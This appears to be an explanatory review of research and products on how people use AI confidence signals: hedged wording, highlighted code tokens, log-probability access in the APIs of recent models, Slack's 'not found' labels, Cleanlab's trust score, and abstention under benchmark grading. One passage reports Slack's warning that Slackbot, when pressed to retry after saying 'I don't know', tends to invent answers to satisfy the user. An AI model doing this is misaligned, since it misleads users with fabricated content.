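- The rest saw an argument that stopped short of the final answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

People answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly alone and 46% after seeing the advice, half of which was wrong. If they had always sided with whichever answer was right, they would have reached 62%. The warning was the only change that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio. Highlighting and hidden answers made people reject more of the bad advice, but seemingly more of the good advice too.

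For the jars, the researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who changes their estimate from 400 to 500 after seeing advice of 600 has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. None of the changes improved the reliance ratio on this task, whatever weight the researchers counted as reliance. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full and lowered their opinion of the advice.

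It is surprising that the fixed warning beat the highlighting, because the warning was the same on right and wrong advice and so didn't indicate which was which. If it helped, it must have made people examine the argument more closely. The result comes from only two LSAT questions and didn't recur with the jars, so it may not be reliable. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

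Developers can also put the doubt in the text of the answer. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, answers that began with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The two phrases express much the same doubt, so the wording must explain the difference. Perhaps the first-person version sounds more like a person admitting ignorance.

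A hedge is most useful when it appears on answers that deserve doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence people had in its answers after reading its explanations. The model's confidence was better calibrated than people's and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

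Both gaps narrowed for all three models in the study when the style of explanation matched the model's confidence. This is one of the more encouraging results because people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. But the researchers got it by applying a selection rule to responses they had already collected, so it is an estimate of how well such a system would work. The study also measured what people believed about the answers, while Bo and colleagues used the harder test of whether people changed their own answers.

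### Marking improbable code and code that needs editing

The clearest test of the score itself comes from a programming study. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Every programmer did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens people were most likely to edit.

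To find those tokens, the team had already asked other programmers to fix the same three solutions. They highlighted a token if at least four out of six people had changed it. The two kinds of highlighting looked the same and covered almost the same amount of text across the three tasks (205 and 203 characters), so they differed only in which tokens they marked.

One task was to convert a number to base 7. The Codex solution had one mistake that mattered for the tests, an extra "0" at the end of every result. The probability highlights were on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the only edit highlight was on the "0".

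| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. Programmers with the edit highlights were significantly faster than those with the probability highlights, but only marginally significantly faster than those with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, even though they look large.

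The edit highlights came from people who had already repaired the same text, so they were far better than any real product could offer for new code. They show roughly what a nearly ideal signal can do. Even so, they saved less than a minute on average, although the time limit probably reduced the measured gain.

In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted explanations of why the tool was uncertain. Participants in the U-Lens study asked for similar explanations, though eight of them thought the finished tool gave too much information.

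### The confidence people infer without being shown a score

People also form their own impressions of confidence, which compete with whatever a display shows. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied these impressions in seven experiments at the University of Waterloo and University College London. In the first, 113 people watched a robot and another person decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

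Faster choices and correct choices both looked more confident. The robot's average confidence rating was 54 and the person's was 46, although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The difference also appeared on general knowledge questions, but it was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

The final experiment tested whether people's beliefs about ability cause this effect. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident. If this also applies to chatbots, someone who has seen a model do well may later think it is confident when it is guessing. These experiments didn't test that, because their agents made simple choices and wrote no text.

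Speed seems to have a different effect with a chatbot. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University gave 240 people a chatbot that responded after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited longer judged the answers to be more carefully considered, according to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026). NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* adds that brief delays also made the answers seem more useful.

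This doesn't necessarily contradict Colombatto and Fleming, since people may believe both that a quick choice shows confidence and that a slow answer shows thought. Readers can infer little from the delay about whether the answer is true. In the chatbot study, the researchers set the delay artificially.

### Why some displays help and others don't

The best-supported explanation for the failures is poor-quality confidence scores. When Vasconcelos and colleagues changed only which tokens they highlighted, people worked at a different speed and made different edits. But better calibration alone wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out.

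A score also has to improve on what readers can already do. In the medical experiment, people without a display accepted 83% of the right answers and rejected 48% of the wrong ones, which made about 66% of their final answers correct. If a flag marked 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, and people reversed every flagged answer and accepted the rest, they would be correct 65% of the time, no better than without the flag. The flag could still help if it caught errors that readers miss, but that would have to be tested in an experiment.

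The evidence on how much text each mark should cover is weaker. Word-level marks did badly in all three experiments that took them directly from token probabilities, but some of the useful edit marks in the code were just as small, such as the one on the single character "0". Whether a mark points to something that could be wrong seems to matter more than how much text it covers. Claim-level marks have an advantage here because a claim can be true or false in a way that a single word like "joined" usually can't.

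The effort needed to check an answer probably matters too. Programmers could run tests, and U-Lens users had a page to consult and a suggestion about what to look for. Bo and colleagues chose tasks that people couldn't solve with a search engine, so participants had a reason to doubt a highlighted word but no easy way to check it. The medical questions were in between, because people could search for answers, but one participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right.

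None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether stakes affect how people use a confidence signal. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to 26 cents, and participants earned 7 cents on average. Nobody in the medical experiment was deciding about their own treatment. A patient might check a doubtful answer much more carefully, or ignore all the marks out of worry.

### Showing readers a distribution check

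These displays all show some form of confidence, but none shows whether the text resembles the model's training data. OLMoTrace comes closest, by highlighting wording that appears in the training corpus. The experiments described here can't show whether its users understand that a statement can match the corpus and still be false.

An "out of distribution" flag may well confuse readers. Some participants in the medical experiment complained that they didn't understand where the uncertainty scores came from, and "uncertain" is a more familiar idea than "out of distribution". A reader could easily mistake "found in the training data" for "verified", and "not found" for "made up".

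Researchers could measure this by showing people a mix of true and false statements, some found in the corpus and some not, with an accurate label, a random label or no label. They would ask people how likely each statement is to be true and whether they would check it. If the accurate label raised belief in false statements as much as in true ones, it would have the same defect as the shaded words in the medical experiment.

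## What deployed products show their users

Those experiments used token probabilities to shade words. Developers request these probabilities through an API, an interface between programs, but they are now hard to get for many of the leading models.

### Who can still get token probabilities

Developers using OpenAI's main API can request the log-probability of each token in an answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at every position, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. But OpenAI's *Changelog* lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support.

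OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. Reasoning can be switched off in some GPT-6 models, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason before they answer, so developers cannot get log-probabilities from them.

Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models and then seems to have withdrawn them. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two Gemini 3 previews had started returning an error. J_Kvt reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, where a reply described it as intended behaviour for all 3.X models. The feature still worked on the older Gemini 2.5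 for J_Kvt but had stopped working for someone in the other discussion.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API send requests to Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, so a program that relies on them gets an ordinary answer with no score. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing and recommends its own API for full access to Claude's features.

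| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, if at all | OpenAI's documentation |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Developers' forum posts |
| Claude, through the compatibility layer | No | Anthropic's documentation |

The table leaves out the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which are newer than the ones in the GPT-6 guide. OpenAI's API reference shows a sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra with fields for log-probabilities. But the sample includes nearly every optional field, so it is weak evidence that this model returns log-probabilities.

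Even a model that returns log-probabilities may return only the chosen token's, which is enough to calculate perplexity but not entropy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got the chosen token's log-probability. Requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error, though GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives without an error.

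Twenty alternatives still give only an approximate entropy. If they cover 97% of the probability and the other 3% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, those remaining tokens add 0.03 × ln(100,000 / 0.03), or about 0.45 nats. This is nearly half the entropy in the example about Australia's capital.

For reasoning models, log-probabilities for the final answer alone would be of limited use. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 204", the model will assign a very high probability to 204 as its answer, whether or not the calculation was right. DeepConf needs token probabilities for the reasoning itself, so it is practical mainly for people who run open models.

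These changes have affected working products. A developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini had to drop log-probabilities and asked, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, for another way to score confidence. The remaining options are to ask the model how confident it is or to compare several answers. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, so comparing five answers takes five requests.

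### Labels for links and people that don't exist

A product can also flag errors without measuring confidence. The workplace chat program Slack does this for its assistant, Slackbot. Slack explains that when Slackbot's answer contains a dead link to a file or message, the software replaces the link with "Link not found". It replaces references to nonexistent channels and people with "Channel not found" and "User not found".

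This check has a big advantage over a confidence score because a workspace has a definite list of channels and members. If the list is up to date and the software reads the name correctly, a channel missing from the list is an error, no matter how confident the model was or whether the name resembles the training data. Looking up names in the public index of Python packages would similarly catch the invented packages in the *HALoGEN* tests, including those that a corpus search would have found.

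But the check covers only whether the people, channels and messages Slackbot mentions exist. If Slackbot writes that Priya approved the budget in the finance channel, and both Priya and the channel exist, the check labels nothing, even if she rejected the budget. A link to a real message would also pass, even if the message has nothing to do with the claim.

Slack recommends reviewing the whole answer carefully when a label appears. This is sensible if errors tend to occur together, which Slack could check by comparing labelled and unlabelled answers. Assuming that an unlabelled answer is reliable is riskier, because the answer may contain no links or names to check.

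For other errors, Slack's tips have users check two of the signals from earlier sections by hand. One tip is to repeat the question in a new chat and see whether the answers are consistent. This is a self-consistency check with two samples, and it misses errors that the model repeats.

Slack also suggests that unfamiliar information is likely to be a hallucination, since Slackbot's answers contain only information the user has access to. This is a kind of distribution check that uses the reader's memory in place of the training data. It doesn't seem very reliable, because an employee of a large company may have access to thousands of messages they have never read, and finding those is a good reason to use an assistant.

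### Source links and document checks

Source links leave more of the checking to the reader. OpenAI's API can cite supplied files in an answer and return the sources a web search used. A product can show these as links, but the model may still have misread the documents.

Software can also compare each claim with the documents. If a company handbook gives employees 25 days of leave and the assistant writes 28, the comparison should catch the mismatch. This task is narrower than judging truth in general because the documents already contain the evidence.

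The result of checking an answer against supplied documents depends on what those documents say. If the handbook is out of date, an answer that copies it correctly will pass. So would an answer naming "Oliver Trump", the invented president in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, if the documents named him. A correct claim that isn't in the documents would fail, as in RAGTruth. A label such as "not in the supplied documents" would therefore be more accurate than "false" or "unreliable".

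### A trust score as a product

Some companies sell the kind of confidence score that researchers test. The startup Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model, for example, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 (*Chatbot answers are all made up*, MIT Technology Review, April 2024).

Cleanlab's software sends the question to one or more language models and checks whether the answers agree. It also swaps words in the question for synonyms to see whether the answers stay the same, and it can have the models comment on each other's answers. These checks work without token probabilities, though Cleanlab planned to add them to later versions.

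Comparing models' answers should work well in an example from Kalai and colleagues, who asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, with three different years and universities, and none had the right title or year. Each answer looks plausible alone, but because they differ, at most one could have been right.

In a demonstration for MIT Technology Review, Cleanlab's chief executive, Curtis Northcutt, asked the company's tool how many times the letter "n" appears in "enter". The tool correctly answered "once" but gave the answer a score of 0.63, which the article treats as a sign not to trust it. A user who rejected every answer scoring below 0.7 would have lost this correct one, though one case can't show whether the score is well calibrated.

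Cleanlab reported that its scores correlate well with accuracy across several models, and that GPT-4 gave more reliable responses with the tool than without it. These are a vendor's results for its own product. Experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues give some independent support to the idea of comparing models, but they tested a different score. The models from 2024 are also long out of date.

The article also gives two results from actual use. Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, searched tens of thousands of company documents for signs of health-care compliance problems. Its staff checked only the documents where the model was least confident. Northcutt said this cut the work by about 80%. At a large bank he didn't name, which had about 100,000 documents, the tool more than halved the number that needed checking by hand.

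These savings say little about the quality of the score. Anyone who checks only 20% of the documents saves 80% of the checking, even if they pick the documents at random. What matters is how many errors are left in the rest. Suppose the model misreads 1,000 of 10,000 documents and staff correct every error in the 2,000 they check:

| How staff choose 2,000 documents | Errors corrected | Errors left in the other 8,000 |
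|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 800 (10%) |
| By a score that puts 70% of errors in the lowest fifth | 700 | 300 (3.75%) |

The work saved is the same in both rows. To find out how well the score worked, the company would have to check a random sample of the documents it had planned to skip. In a sample of 400, it would expect to find about 40 errors in the first row and 15 in the second.

A score like this can also be too expensive for ordinary chat. The tool sends several queries for every question, which takes longer and costs more than a single answer. Paying for ten queries makes sense if it saves a lawyer an hour, but probably not if someone wants a recipe. Cleanlab therefore aimed the tool at work that would otherwise require expensive experts.

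### Answering "I don't know"

A model can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of flagging it. This avoids readers ignoring a warning or misunderstanding a score. But readers lose the answers that would have been right, and can't decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score.

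They compare a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly with an otherwise similar one that guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

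The usual score ranks the guessing model higher, although 36 of its answers are wrong. Subtracting a point for each error reverses the ranking.

If a right answer earns one point and an error loses *c* points, an answer with a chance *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, and above 75% if it is three. The choice of penalty is a judgement about how bad errors are, so a benchmark with a single penalty can't suit both a trivia game and a pharmacy.

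Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know". They don't think adding a few more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because a developer could do well on those and still fall behind on all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of the hallucination in actual products comes from benchmarks, because developers also train on human preferences and other goals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some of this training reduces hallucinations. The best support for their view is the effect of Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, but that reward changes the training, and developers can use it without changing any public benchmark.

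A model that is unsure can also give a less precise answer. For Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have been right and somewhat useful, but the models in such tests tend to give an exact date. A model could also ask for missing information. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. If so, it should do better on questions like the one about the dog's medicine, but OpenAI's guide includes no measurements.

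The same guide includes prompts for developers who find that the model stops too often for user input. One is an instruction to infer what the user wants and "bias towards action". These prompts are mainly for carrying out tasks without stopping for permission, which can be reasonable. But each developer can prompt the model to guess instead, so the company that trains it doesn't fully control how often it stops for input.

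Slack warns that if Slackbot answers "I don't know" and a user asks it to try again without adding any information, it is likely to start hallucinating to satisfy them. So an abstention is useful only if the user accepts it or responds with new information, such as the name of the right channel.

### What reports from users can't show

Slack lets users report hallucinations with a thumbs-down button, if their organisation allows it. These reports can reveal patterns, such as a type of question that often gets wrong answers. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out the errors users don't notice, which do the most harm. Better labels could even increase the number of reports by making errors easier to see.

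A measured error rate wouldn't show whether a flag helps either. MIT Technology Review cites a 2023 finding from the startup Vectara that chatbots invent information at least 3% of the time. The figure is old, and it doesn't account for readers who would have caught the mistakes without help or ignored a flag.

A company would need a comparison group to measure how much a flag helps. Slack could show its labels to a random half of users and record how often people in each half pass on an invented name. The benefit may be small for dead links, since anyone who clicks one finds out that it doesn't work. It could be larger for invented names of people and channels, because a reader might copy a plausible name into a message without clicking anything.

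The comparison should also count errors that the labels can't catch, such as the claim that Priya approved the budget. If people who saw labels passed on more of these errors, they were probably treating unlabelled text as checked, as one participant in the U-Lens study expected to do.
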